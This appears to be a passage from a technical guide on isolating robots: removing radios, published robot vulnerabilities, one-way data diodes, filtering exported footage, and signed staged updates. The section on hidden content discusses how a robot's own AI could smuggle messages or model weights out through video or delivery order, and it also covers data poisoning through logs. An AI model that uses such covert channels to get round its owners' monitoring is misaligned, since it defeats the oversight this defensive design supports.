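Disconnecting a part falls between the two. Unplugging a radio module from its power supply stops it as surely as removal does, but a technician can plug it back in, so the owner should put a numbered seal over the connector. Unplugging only the antenna is a common but poor shortcut, because the radio still works at a shorter range and an intruder can recover some of the lost range with a better antenna.

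Removing the radios isn't always practical. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth often share one chip, which the maker may have soldered to the main board, and the robot may not start without it. The owner can ask the maker for a version without radios. If there isn't one, the inventory should list the radios as present but switched off.

When a robot has to stay connected, its settings can still help protect it. A 2026 flaw in Universal Robots' arms let any computer on the same factory network take over the controller. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* reports that the attack worked only if a particular service was switched on. A factory that had switched the service off was protected before version 5.25.1 fixed the flaw, and could keep its arms on the network.

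### Testing what remains

To check for radio transmissions, a technician puts the robot in a shielded room, which blocks signals from nearby phones, and watches a spectrum analyser, an instrument that shows signal strength at each frequency. The robot should start up, work, charge, report a fault and shut down during the test, because a radio may be active in only one of those states.

The analyser can miss two kinds of radio in a robot that appears silent. A cellular modem normally listens for a base station before it transmits, so it may not transmit in a shielded room but start transmitting outside. The test room therefore needs a simulated base station. A device that only receives, such as a remote shutdown receiver, emits almost nothing to measure. To find one, testers need to check the teardown photographs and then try sending it a command.

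Traffic capture records the messages the robot exchanges with other machines. It is most informative before the owner removes anything, when the robot can still join a monitored network and the owner can see what it tries to contact. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) describes a ten-minute capture from a G1 in September 2025. The robot connected to outside servers within five seconds of starting, sent them a status report every five minutes without notifying its operator, and reconnected within seconds when a link dropped.

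The captured messages held battery readings, body tilt, joint forces and temperatures, a list of running services and computer load. The researchers also found programs that collect sound and could stream video to the cloud, but say they couldn't confirm that either left the robot. The contents of the reports are therefore less clear than the paper's summary suggests when it describes a robot that continuously sends out data from several kinds of sensor. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a security company that has an interest in alarming findings, although the paper also describes the G1's security as the most mature the researchers have seen in a commercial robot.

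Their figures leave a gap too. Each report was about 4.6 kilobytes, so ten minutes would produce three at most, or roughly 14 kilobytes. The paper also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits a second to the main server during the capture:

1,030,000 bits per second × 600 seconds ÷ 8 = about 77 megabytes

That is over 5,000 times as much data as the reports account for. Either the rate was measured during a short burst, or the researchers didn't identify most of the traffic. An owner doing the same test should add up the volume sent to each address and keep looking until the identified messages account for it.

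The capture also has to run long enough to catch infrequent connections. Ten minutes is plenty for a robot that reports every five minutes, but a ten-minute capture begun at a random time has less than a 1% chance of catching a robot that contacts its maker for ten seconds once a day. A week is a more sensible minimum. A capture on the building's Wi-Fi will still miss anything a robot like the Yarbo sends over 4G.

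### Flaws that remain when the internet is gone

Unitree's robots let a phone set up their Wi-Fi over Bluetooth. In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre disclosed that anyone in Bluetooth range could use this feature to take complete control of the robot. The flaw affected two humanoids, the G1 and H1, and two four-legged models, the Go2 and B2. All of them share a codebase, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Every unit used the same encryption keys, so a key from one robot worked on the rest. Particle News' *Researchers Expose UniPwn Flaws Letting Hackers Seize Unitree Robots and Spread Infections* reports that Unitree acknowledged the problem within days and promised updates.

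In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, a report on another way in through the same setup feature, this time on the G1 EDU. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two flaws, each of which gives an intruder complete control of the computer that moves the robot. One requires access to the robot's local network, by cable or through the robot's own access point. The other requires being within Bluetooth range and having the robot's secret key, which Unitree's cloud service would give to anyone with a Unitree account, even if they didn't own the robot.

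Laflamme warned that an intruder could spy through the camera and microphone or disable collision detection on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), according to Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026). Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026).

Unitree corrected the cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published. The correction protected offline robots immediately because it required no change to the robots, but it didn't cancel keys already obtained. The flaws on the robot itself took longer to fix. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that firmware 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, is supposed to block the attack, although Laflamme has not checked it. An offline G1 stays exposed until someone brings that version to the robot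 and installs it.

Keeping the G1 off the internet would not have prevented the Bluetooth attack, because the intruder brings the internet connection. Laflamme could obtain the key on his own device and then, over Bluetooth, make the robot join a Wi-Fi network he controlled. Removing the Bluetooth radio would have closed this route, the 2025 one, and any undiscovered routes that use Bluetooth.

The same short-range links can carry an attack from one robot to another. Makris and Finisterre said that an infected robot could look for others in range and take them over on its own. Laflamme tested this with only two G1s in one room, so nobody knows how far an infection would spread in a busy warehouse. In a demonstration at GEEKCon, a security event, one robot compromised another that was offline.

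Suppose a site has ten offline humanoids with working Bluetooth and sends one away for repair. If that robot comes back infected, it could infect the other nine over Bluetooth in the charging room without any of them connecting to a network. Removing the radios from all ten prevents this. A site that can't remove them should keep a returning robot well out of range of the others until staff have reloaded its software.

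Some robots need a radio to do their job. Soldiers and security teams steer the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics, over its internal Wi-Fi. INCIBE's advisory describes three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the controller app. Anyone on that Wi-Fi could watch the cameras, steer the robot or trigger its emergency stop without logging in. A modified app could join a live session unnoticed. An intruder on the local network could shut out the real operator and keep control. NVD's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026), the US record of the third flaw, dates from July, and in December Modern Robotics & A.I. still reported no fix.

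Cutting the Vision 60's internet access would not remove this threat. Removing its Wi-Fi would, but the operator would also lose control of the robot, so an owner would need a different, authenticated link or a place where no stranger can get within range. If neither is available, this robot is wrong for the site, based on the inventory.

Hand controllers may also use a radio that a Wi-Fi and Bluetooth scan doesn't cover. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk for the German hackers' association CCC, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao reported flaws in Unitree's Bluetooth, cloud service and LoRa, a low-power radio with a much longer range than Bluetooth.

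### Flaws outside the robot

The most serious published flaw in Shark robot vacuums was in the maker's cloud, so an owner could have missed it even after inspecting every part of the vacuum. Each vacuum carries a digital certificate that identifies it to the cloud service. The researcher tokay0 found that he could use one vacuum's certificate to send commands to others in the same cloud region. He tested this on two vacuums he had bought and took control of the second. On models that had them, he also reached the live camera, home map and Wi-Fi password. SharkNinja fixed the permissions on its own servers by 20 July 2026, and there is no public evidence that criminals had exploited the flaw.

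An air gap would have stopped this attack. Filtered internet access would have helped much less, because the commands came from the server that normally controls the vacuum. One Yarbo owner, a retired Microsoft network architect, had put his mower on a separate guest network with custom filters. Makris could still locate it, and a reporter turned up at the owner's door. Yarbo said it had built in the access deliberately to provide support, so the problem here was the supplier's own maintenance account.

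The companion phone is easy to overlook because it belongs to a person. Laflamme's *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026) describes a Go2 flaw that an intruder could exploit by altering data that the app stores on the phone. This gave the intruder complete control of the robot, and a button on the hand controller could trigger the exploit again later. If an employee takes that phone home each evening, the robot is indirectly connected to the internet, because data altered on the phone overnight can reach the robot the next day.

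The table compares two owners. One keeps the robot off the internet but leaves its radios working, and the other removes the radios as well.

| Published flaw | Off the internet, radios working | Radios removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree Bluetooth setup, 2025 | Still open to anyone in range | Closed |
| G1 EDU over Bluetooth, 2026 | Still open to anyone in range who has the key | Closed |
| G1 EDU over the local network, 2026 | Still open through the robot's access point or a cable | Open only by cable |
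| Vision 60 | Still open on the robot's Wi-Fi | Closed, but the operator loses wireless control |
| Shark vacuums | Closed | Closed |
| Yarbo mowers | Remote access closed, if the owner cuts 4G too | Remote access closed |

### What a count of flaws can't show

Researchers chose which robots to examine, so these cases may not be typical. A broader source is the open database of published flaws in robots, drones and related AI software that the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched on 2 December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that an attacker could exploit 897 of 1,134 assessed flaws (79.1%) over a network or from nearby. Only 8 required touching the hardware. The other 229 presumably require existing access to the machine, such as a user account.

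Of the 255 records specific to robots, 167 describe flaws that someone could exploit over a network without logging in and without any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255, or about half, compared with 90% for AI software.

Those figures are a good reason to start with radios and network ports, but physical ports still need attention. Researchers get little credit for breaking into a machine they have already opened, and makers often decline to treat this as a flaw, so few such reports reach a database. Once the owner has removed the radios, a physical port may be the easiest remaining way in.

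We also cannot use the count of recorded flaws to rank robots by security. A model with no recorded flaws may be secure, or nobody may have looked for them. The Shark flaw potentially affected hundreds of thousands of vacuums, but it would count the same as a flaw in a rare laboratory robot. Totals will probably rise even if robots become more secure, because looking for flaws has become easier. IOActive (2026), a security company, argues that AI has removed the need for specialist robotics knowledge.

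A status of "no confirmed fix" can also be incomplete or soon out of date. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* explains that *CVE*, the standard public list of flaws, omits information about fixes, so anyone compiling a database has to find it elsewhere. The G1 EDU flaws had no confirmed firmware fix on 28 August 2026, but four days later there was a version that might contain one.

The group may also not be independent. Researchers from the security firm VicOne organise its hacking event, according to CTFtime, a site that lists such contests. VicOne calls the community vendor-neutral, but the firm also sells robot security. The group's independence matters most for its estimate that 81 of the robot flaws could have serious physical effects, because that estimate is the group's own judgement and isn't based on recorded attacks.

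### A worked inventory

In a hypothetical example, a hospital wants an air-gapped humanoid robot to unpack boxes in one storeroom. The robot's channels resemble those of the machines above.

| Channel | Purpose | Decision | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module | Setup, phone app, robot's own access point | Remove | Photograph the empty socket. Measure both radios' frequencies from start-up to shutdown |
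| Cellular modem | Updates and status reports | Remove, with its SIM card | Photograph. Repeat the measurement beside a simulated base station |
| Hand controller radio | Steering and remote stop | Remove, and fit a wired controller | Press every button on the old controller. The robot should not react |
| Short-range tag reader | Staff badges | Disconnect and seal | Hold up a valid badge. Nothing should appear in the log |
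| Satellite positioning receiver | Location outdoors | Remove | Photograph. Take the robot outside and confirm that it finds no position |
| Ethernet port | Import and export | Keep, behind a locked cover | Scan for services. Only the approved one should answer |
| USB and debugging connectors | Repair | Disconnect and seal | Plug in a keyboard and a memory stick. The robot should ignore both |
| Charging contacts | Power | Keep the power contacts and disconnect any for data | Check each contact with a meter and open the dock to look for radios |
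| Phone app | Setup | Do not use | Try to connect with a fresh installation |
| Maintenance laptop | Diagnosis and loading software | Keep one on site, with its radios removed | Photograph the laptop's interior and check its logs for other connections |
| Supplier account | Remote support and key storage | Close it, and ask the supplier to delete the keys | Try to log in. Get written confirmation of the deletion |
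| Cameras and microphones | Work and spoken requests | Keep the cameras and disconnect the microphones | Speak to the robot. It should not respond |

The supplier account has the weakest evidence in the table, since a hospital can't inspect the supplier's servers to confirm that the keys are gone. But with the radios removed, an intruder who had the keys couldn't use them from nearby, so the hospital can accept the supplier's word. Accepting it would be unwise if the robot still had Bluetooth.

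Removing the hand controller's radio places the greatest burden on the hospital, which now needs a stop button on the robot itself and someone close enough to press it. With the microphones disconnected, staff have to type their requests or choose from a menu on the wired controller.

After the changes, data can enter through the Ethernet port, the wired controller and the cameras. The wired controller wasn't part of the original robot, so it needs its own row before the robot goes into service. Any channel added during a repair also needs a row before the robot is used again. For example, a replacement main board may have a Wi-Fi chip soldered on, in which case the photograph of the old board's empty socket is no longer evidence that the robot has no Wi-Fi.

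## Getting data out through a one-way link

The hospital's storeroom robot still has one Ethernet port, which staff use for both import and export. Suppose the robot's maker wants the camera recordings to improve the robot's model. Staff could carry the recordings out on a disk, or connect the port to a computer in the building that sends them on through a data diode. The disk is cheaper for one robot, but becomes a daily chore for dozens. A disk that travels back and forth can also bring in unwanted data.

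### How the hardware enforces one direction

An ordinary fibre-optic link usually has two strands of glass, and each end has a transmitter for one strand and a receiver for the other. A simple data diode uses a single strand, with only a transmitter at the inside end and only a receiver at the outside end. A command from outside can't cross because the outside end can't produce light and the inside end can't detect it. Even an intruder who controls the computers at both ends can't reverse the link without physically changing the equipment.

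Standard network equipment often shuts down a link when no light comes back, so engineers have to turn this check off. Some products sold as diodes enforce the direction in software rather than hardware, so a flaw or a wrong setting could open a return path. A buyer should ask which kind a product is, then open the inside unit and photograph it to show that it has no receiver.

### Why ordinary file transfers fail

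Most file transfers use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). The sender requests a connection and waits for a reply. Once the connection is open, the receiver acknowledges the data as it arrives, and the sender resends anything that isn't acknowledged. Across a diode, the first reply never arrives, so the sender times out before sending any of the file. The sender also normally needs a reply to find the receiver's hardware address, so engineers have to enter that address by hand.

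The usual solution is to put a proxy, a computer that stands in for the far end, on each side of the diode. The robot sends the file over an ordinary connection to the inside proxy, which acknowledges and stores it. This proxy then splits the file into numbered blocks, gives each a checksum (a short number that shows whether the contents have changed), and sends them through the diode without waiting for replies. The outside proxy checks the blocks, puts them in order and passes the file on over another ordinary connection.

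The robot's confirmation therefore shows only that the inside proxy has the file. If the outside proxy was switched off and the robot has since deleted its recording, the only copy is on the inside proxy. The inside proxy also gets no signal when the outside one falls behind, so its owner has to set a transfer speed that the slower machine can sustain.

The US Naval Research Laboratory built a compromise called the Network Pump, which moves data into a protected network and lets a limited stream of acknowledgements back out. The acknowledgements make transfers more reliable, but an intruder who controls both ends can send a message by varying the delay before each one.

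### Sending a day of camera footage

This worked example shows what a diode can carry. A robot has three cameras, each recording 5 megabits a second, and works for eight hours:

3 × 5 megabits per second × 28,800 seconds = 432,000 megabits = 54 GB

A 1-gigabit-per-second link carries this in 7.2 minutes, so 100 robots need 12 hours if the link does nothing else and wastes no capacity.

Suppose the proxy sends the footage in 1 MB blocks and each block has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of being lost. One robot's footage fills 54,000 blocks a day, so on average 0.54 blocks are lost each day, and the outside proxy cannot request them again.

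Each block holds 1.6 seconds of footage from one camera. Losing one would barely affect training, but it might seriously hamper an accident investigation. The loss is much worse if the software packs the whole day into one compressed or encrypted archive, because a single missing block can make the archive unreadable. About 42% of these daily archives would lose at least one block, so the owner should send many small files instead.

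Sending everything twice makes the chance of losing a block, meaning both of its copies, 1 in 10 billion. Across 100 robots, that means losing about one block every five years instead of 54 a day. But sending each day's data twice takes 24 hours even if the link carries nothing else. Real links also use some capacity for addresses and checksums, so the backlog would grow every day.

Error-correcting codes give more protection with much less extra data. In the simplest code, the proxy adds one extra block to every 100. Each bit of the extra block records whether the 100 blocks have an odd or even number of ones in that position. If one block goes missing, the outside proxy can work out its contents from the other 99 and the extra block. Codes such as Reed–Solomon can add two extra blocks and recover any two missing blocks.

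| Method | Time for 100 robots | Permanent loss across 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Send once | 12 hours | 54 blocks a day |
| One extra block per 100 | 12 hours 7 minutes | About once every 37 days |
| Two extra blocks per 100 | 12 hours 14 minutes | About once every 300 years |
| Send everything twice | 24 hours | About once every 5 years |

The 300-year figure is not credible, because real losses tend to come in bursts. If the outside proxy freezes for one second, it misses 125 blocks in a row, which is more than a whole group. The inside proxy can guard against this by sending the first block of every group, then the second of every group, and so on. Each of 125 groups then loses only one block in a one-second freeze, and the code can repair them all. An owner who sends everything twice should likewise leave some hours between the copies.

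None of these methods prevents data loss during a long power cut on the outside, so the inside proxy should keep the originals for about a week. This takes about 38 terabytes for 100 robots. Someone outside can then phone staff inside and ask them to resend a batch. The phone call is also a return path, but it is slow and the person who answers can refuse the request.

### Where diodes are established practice

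The best-documented users of one-way links are nuclear power stations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires every power reactor operator to have a cybersecurity plan. Operators typically base it on the agency's Regulatory Guide 5.71 or on industry guidance, according to its inspector general (NRC OIG, 2026). A 2022 draft of the guide's current revision gives an example of an acceptable design with five nested security levels. In this example, safety and security equipment belongs in Level 4, and data may flow only from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. Where a design needs one-way communication, the NRC prefers to enforce it with hardware, with the transmitter on the more protected side. *Cybersecurity*, a public page from the US nuclear industry's trade body, NEI, claims that data in the plants "only goes one way: out".

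These guides describe acceptable methods but do not require them. NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft that also covers newer reactor designs, says only that operators "may" use diodes to limit a network's boundary. It also calls for further analysis of the defences wherever a plant uses remote operation, autonomous operation or AI, so a plant with an AI robot would need that analysis even if it used a diode.

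In the power industry more widely, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) recommends one-way methods for separating the systems that operate equipment from those that monitor and diagnose it. A robot's maker is in a similar position when it wants to monitor its machines but doesn't need to command them.

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers industrial sites in general and describes the diode as an alternative to a firewall. A diode placed between Layers 2 and 3 may protect the machinery in Layers 0 to 2 from an attack that begins in a higher layer. NRC gives its most protected equipment the highest number, while NIST gives the sensors and motors the lowest, so a designer who uses both guides and mixes up the numbering could install the diode backwards.

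Defence networks have long used diodes to bring data into a classified network without letting secrets out. The *Data Diode Standard Template* from Saudi Arabia's cybersecurity authority, the NCA, requires organisations to list every diode in an inventory, and a robot's channel inventory should list its diode too.

Robots complicate this practice because they move, unlike a power station's instruments. A robot can connect to the diode by cable at its charging dock, but then nobody outside sees its data until it docks. Or it can send its data by radio to a site-only network with the diode at the edge. This allows live monitoring, but the robot keeps a radio that a nearby intruder might use.

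### Checks before the data leaves

A diode passes on whatever it receives, including recordings that show a patient's face. The owner therefore needs a checking station, a separate machine that holds data for examination before it crosses the boundary. To protect privacy, the station has to be inside the boundary, because deleting a face after the recording has crossed is too late. NIST notes that sites vary considerably in how they control outgoing traffic, and advises them to consider making the rules for it as strict as those for incoming traffic.

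Some robot makers already filter recordings this way. *Data security is the foundation of trust in physical AI* (Fankhauser, 2026) recommends blurring faces, removing voices and blacking out number plates before data leaves the customer's control. Fankhauser, who runs the four-legged inspection robot maker ANYbotics, offers this as an alternative to the air gap, which he thinks deprives robots of too many updates and too much shared learning. He gives no figures for how often the filters miss something.

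Even a good filter can miss a lot of faces in this much video. If each camera takes 30 images a second, the three cameras take about 2.6 million images in a shift. If one image in 100 shows a face and the software misses one face in 100, about 260 images with a visible face would leave the building every day from each robot. Blurring faces also doesn't hide a name badge or a distinctive walk.

Exporting less video is more dependable than improving the filter. If the robot exports only the 30 seconds around each of 20 failed tasks, its daily footage falls from 54 GB to about 1.1 GB. The number of missed faces falls to about five, if faces are no more common in those clips than in the rest of the footage. Sending everything twice also becomes practical, since it would take only half an hour for 100 robots.

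The station can remove voices by deleting the whole soundtrack. Floor plans are harder to remove, because even if the station deletes the robot's map file, anyone can plot the corridors from a log that still lists the robot's position every second. The station should remove these positions or give them relative to the object the robot is handling. Even then, somebody could partly reconstruct a room from enough video.

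Reducing an image's resolution helps hide small details. Shrinking it from 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to 480 by 270 leaves one-sixteenth of the pixels, and letters on a patient's chart go from 20 pixels high to 5, which is probably too small to read. But a face that was 160 pixels wide is still 40 wide, and a colleague might recognise it. The maker also loses the fine detail that would show why the robot dropped a thin cable.

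The station should then convert everything to a simple format with a fixed list of fields. A battery report, for example, might contain a robot number from 1 to 100, a time, a charge from 0 to 100% and a temperature for each joint in whole degrees. Whole degrees are safer because a temperature with twelve decimal places could hide a message in its last digits. The station holds back any record with an extra field, a value out of range, or text where a number belongs. A person should review these records, because a new field may be the first sign that an update has changed what the robot records.

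### Hidden content

The robot's AI, or an intruder who has altered the robot's software, might hide a message in data that looks normal. The station removes some of these messages by re-encoding each video, which means decoding it into plain images and compressing them again. This discards location tags, comments and anything attached after the end of the file. Because video compression throws away fine detail, it also tends to destroy messages hidden in tiny changes of brightness. The decoding software may have flaws that a malicious file can exploit, so it should run on a machine that staff can wipe and that is used for nothing else.

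Some hidden messages survive re-encoding. Film companies mark copies of their films with patterns designed to last through compression, and an intruder could hide a message in the same way. The robot's actions can also carry a message. If a robot may choose the order of ten deliveries, it has 3,628,800 possible orders, enough to spell out any four letters. Re-encoding can't remove this message because the images and log entries accurately record what the robot did.

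This is also why re-encoding can't prove that no hidden signal remains. Suppose a robot visits shelf 3 first. It may have done so because the shelf was closest, or because "shelf 3 first" is a prearranged signal. The recording is identical in both cases, so examining the file can't show which reason is the true one.

The owner can, however, limit how much data a robot could hide in what it sends. If the site's own scheduling software fixes the delivery order, the robot can't use that order to signal. A report of exactly 1,000 bytes, sent at the same time each day, can carry at most 1,000 bytes of hidden data, so a robot would need about 38,000 years to send out a copy of a 14 GB model. With 54 GB of video a day, it could do so in 26 days by hiding data in just 1% of the stream. This gives an owner who worries about the robot's own AI a strong reason to export small reports instead of video.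 If the owner worries mainly about patients' privacy, missed faces are a much more likely problem than hidden messages.

### What a diode leaves open

An export-only diode blocks return traffic but doesn't prevent leaks. An import-only diode stops data from leaking back through the link, but it lets in malicious files as easily as good ones. Attacks are harder because the attacker can't see whether a file worked or adjust the next attempt, though some attacks need only one file.

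Owners who need to send data both ways sometimes install two diodes facing opposite directions, which together form a two-way link. A request can leave through one and the answer can arrive through the other. Some commercial gateways combine several diodes to carry two-way web traffic in real time. The pair is still somewhat useful, because each direction can have its own checking station that all data must pass through. But safety depends on those checks, so an owner who describes the arrangement as "protected by data diodes" is claiming too much.

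The NRC likewise states in its 2022 draft that a diode alone is not adequate protection. An attacker can bypass it through a supplier, a memory stick, a wireless connection or physical access to the equipment.

### Exported logs come back as training data

When the maker trains its next model on recordings that the hospital sent out through the diode, some of the information in them ends up in the model's weights. That information returns when the hospital imports the model a few months later, even though the diode is working correctly and no signal has travelled backwards through it.

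Someone who can't reach the robot's software might still influence it through its cameras or logs. If a log records a collision as a successful delivery, the next model trained on it could learn the wrong behaviour. Doing this deliberately is data poisoning, and the next import has to be checked for its effects. Faulty sensors can cause similar damage without an attacker.

The effect also spreads beyond one site. Fankhauser describes keeping each customer's data separate, with its own encryption keys, while using anonymised data from all customers to improve the whole fleet. This stops customers from seeing each other's data, but a misleading record from a warehouse can still affect a robot in a hospital.

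The privacy checks also change the training data. A model trained only on footage of people with blurred faces may be worse at detecting the people the robot works around, whose faces are not blurred. The maker should test for this before relying on filtered footage, particularly if the model helps keep the robot away from people.

The checking station should label each batch with the site, robot, date, software version and filters applied. If a new model behaves badly, the maker can then find the batches that model learned from and retrain without the suspect ones. The inside proxy can also sign each batch cryptographically, which shows that nobody altered it after export but can't show that the robot's recordings were accurate. The hospital should keep some recordings that it never exports, so that its staff can test the next model on footage the model can't have trained on.

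## Letting updates in through staged checks

The retrained model comes back to the hospital as a 14 GB file of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading it how the robot will behave. An air gap doesn't stop an approved update, so the hospital should use a staged import, which means fetching the file to a checking station, examining and testing it, and only then loading it onto the robot. A staged import can't guarantee that the file is harmless, but it can catch many bad files and limit how many robots receive the ones it misses.

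### Rules borrowed from government networks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a pattern for importing data safely into sensitive networks. Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure from a vendor of file-cleaning software, outlines its three parts. The importer turns complex files into a simple format, such as a plain list of fields, which gives an attacker far fewer places to hide something. The importer also checks the structure and meaning of the result, and prevents active code, such as spreadsheet macros, from running at the destination.

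The NCSC is retiring this pattern, and Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that new patterns will replace the original import and export ones over time. A May bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Cyber security* (2026), lists six new design principles and mentions templates to follow. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) warns against treating the boundary as a single appliance that removes the risk. The old steps still make sense as parts of a longer sequence, but a designer should look for the new templates before citing the old pattern as current advice.

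Other governments have similar rules. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB (2025), recommends converting data that crosses a security boundary and considers this safer than sanitising, which removes only the dangerous parts of a file. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) requires staff who import data by hand to scan it for malicious and active content and to quarantine anything that fails until someone reviews it. Its earlier guide (2025) lists data diodes and content filters among the usual equipment.

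These rules suit documents better than robot updates. An update consists largely of code that the robot has to run, so "prevent active code" can't apply to all of it, and the code that is let through has to be tested instead.

### The steps of an import

The procedure below combines the government rules with practice from vehicle updates. It isn't taken from a robot standard.

1. Fetch the update on an ordinary online computer. Move it to the checking station through an inward data diode or on a disc that nobody can rewrite. The station itself never goes online.
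2. Verify the signatures, version number and expiry date.
3. Convert maps, settings and instructions to simple formats.
4. Scan everything for known malicious software, and for code in files that should contain none. Quarantine any failures.
5. Run the new version in simulation, beside the old one, on the same tasks.
6. Run it on one real robot in a cage, with a power switch outside.
7. Load it by cable onto a few working robots at a dock, and wait.
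8. Load the remaining robots in growing groups.
9. Keep the previous version on each robot in case the new one has to come off.

The site has to verify a file's signature before converting the file, because the signature covers the exact contents and any change invalidates it. The site then has to sign the converted copy with its own key, and the robots have to accept that key. Whoever controls the station could then sign files that the robots would accept, so the robots should accept the site's key only for maps and instructions. The site can also keep the key on a card that a second employee brings.

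All conversion should finish before testing starts. If the station compresses a model's weights after the cage test, the robots will run a model that nobody has tested. Just before loading a model, the dock should compare its file with the one that passed the test.

### What a signature proves

To sign a file, the maker computes its hash, a short number that changes if the file changes, and combines it with a private key. The robot holds the matching public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to create them. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved this exact file.

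A valid signature doesn't show that the file is the right one to install today. The Update Framework's *Security* lists several attacks that use genuine files. In a rollback attack, someone supplies an old version with a known flaw. In a freeze attack, someone keeps supplying the version already installed so that the machine never detects a newer one. A mix-and-match attack combines files from different releases. An offline G1 humanoid that accepted any firmware signed by Unitree would install even a release from before the September 2026 fix.

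The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for preventing these attacks and for limiting the damage when someone steals a key. It divides the signing among four roles, which The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* describes:

- Root names the keys for every role and sets how many signatures each role needs.
- Targets lists the update files, with their sizes and hashes.
- Snapshot lists the current version of each targets list, so that nobody can mix files from different dates.
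- Timestamp identifies the latest snapshot. It expires quickly, so a machine can notice when someone is withholding news of updates.

Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, worked out what a thief could do with each role's keys. They assumed the thief can also answer the machine's requests for updates, which at an isolated site would mean controlling what arrives at the dock. They called the snapshot role "release", but the table uses today's name.

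| Roles whose keys the thief holds | Install malicious software | Hide new updates | Mix releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | For a limited time | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | For a limited time | Yes |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | For a limited time | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The targets keys matter more than the table suggests. Makers often keep the timestamp key on an online server so it can sign automatically, and some do the same with the snapshot key. Samuel and colleagues therefore warn that these two keys may not be major obstacles to an intruder. If an intruder controls that server, the targets keys are the last protection against malicious software, so the maker should keep them offline.

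The maker can also require several signatures for one role. Uptane, a version of TUF for vehicles, suggests 5 of 8 keys for root and 3 of 4 for targets. Suppose each key has an independent 1% chance of theft in a year. The chance of losing at least three of the four targets keys is then:

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ = about 0.000004, or 1 in 250,000

With a single key, the chance would be 1 in 100. But the improvement depends on thefts being independent. If all four key holders use the same model of laptop, or keep their keys in the same safe, a thief could steal all four keys in one intrusion.

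An attacker may be able to get malicious files signed without stealing the key. In 2008 an intruder at Red Hat, a Linux distributor, got malicious versions of a common program signed, though Red Hat believed the key had never left its special hardware. Samuel and colleagues treat the ability to have any file signed as equivalent to holding the key. A maker should therefore require each key holder to check, on a separate machine, what they are about to sign.

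This also provides a concrete way to enforce RAND's rule on human authorisation. If an AI helps to write a robot's controller, at least one of the required signatures can be required to come from a key that only a person can use.

### Uptane on a robot with no network

Uptane adds a second source of instructions. An image repository lists every approved file and signs the list with offline keys. A director repository selects which of those files each vehicle should install and signs its selections automatically. The vehicle's main computer installs a file only if both repositories agree on it. An intruder who takes over the director can choose the wrong approved files but can't add a new one.

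Small computers inside a vehicle may lack the power for this full check, so Uptane lets them check only the director's list. Someone who holds the director's key and can send messages on the vehicle's internal wiring could then give them malicious software. Robots have small computers too, such as motor controllers, which may enforce the limits on speed and force. A buyer should ask which check each controller performs. If a controller performs only the weaker check, the safest choice is one that accepts new software only when a technician opens the casing.

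The normal Uptane process needs a two-way connection because the vehicle first reports what it has installed. *Offline Updates* (Oster and Wise, 2021) describes an approved extension for isolated machines. Staff carry a bundle that holds the update files, the signed lists from both repositories and the full series of root files. The robot works through the root files in order, so it can accept keys that changed while it was offline. It then checks the signatures, refuses older or expired lists, and confirms that both repositories describe the same files. Toradex's *How to use secure offline updates with TorizonCore* shows how to set an existing Uptane program to accept these bundles and refuse online updates.

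Expiry dates work only if the robot has a trustworthy clock. If the clock runs far ahead, the robot will reject good updates, and if it runs behind, the robot may accept expired ones. Uptane advises against getting the time from satellite positioning because attackers can fake the signal. The hospital removed the satellite receiver anyway, so it needs an on-site clock that staff check.

How long each list stays valid is a compromise between tolerating late deliveries and limiting the use of old bundles. If deliveries are monthly and lists last 35 days, a week's holiday delay would make the robot reject its next update. But if lists last a year, someone could keep supplying the same old bundle for up to a year before the robot rejected it. A limit of about 60 days would tolerate one missed delivery. Staff should also have another way to find out the latest version number, such as phoning the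 maker.

Isolation also makes stolen keys harder to revoke. A connected robot can receive a new root file the same day, but an offline robot keeps trusting the stolen key until someone carries the new file in. To exploit that delay, the thief must still get a malicious bundle to the dock. Uptane recommends updating vehicles by hand after a serious key theft, and an isolated site already updates its robots that way.

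Uptane blocks older software by default, but it allows rollback through a release counter. The maker raises the counter only when an update fixes something critical, and a robot can go back to any version with the same counter value. Keeping one old copy of the 14 GB model for rollback takes another 14 GB of storage. After a security fix, the site should delete the old copy once the trial period ends, or an intruder could use it to bring the flaw back.

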